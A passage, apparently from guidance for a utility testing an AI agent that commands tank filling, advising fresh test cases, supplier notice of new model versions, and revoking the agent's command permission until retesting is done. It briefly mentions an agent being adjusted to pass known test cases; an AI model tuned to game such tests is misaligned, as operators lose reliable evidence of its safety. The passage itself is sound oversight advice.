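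Retesting is easier if the utility keeps its test cases and can run them overnight. It should add new cases each time, because a contractor who has seen the old ones may have adjusted the agent to pass them. The contract should require the model's supplier to announce a new version early enough for the utility to complete all four stages of testing. If the supplier replaces the model sooner, the utility should withdraw the agent's permission to send commands and leave control of filling the tank to the PLC until the tests are finished.
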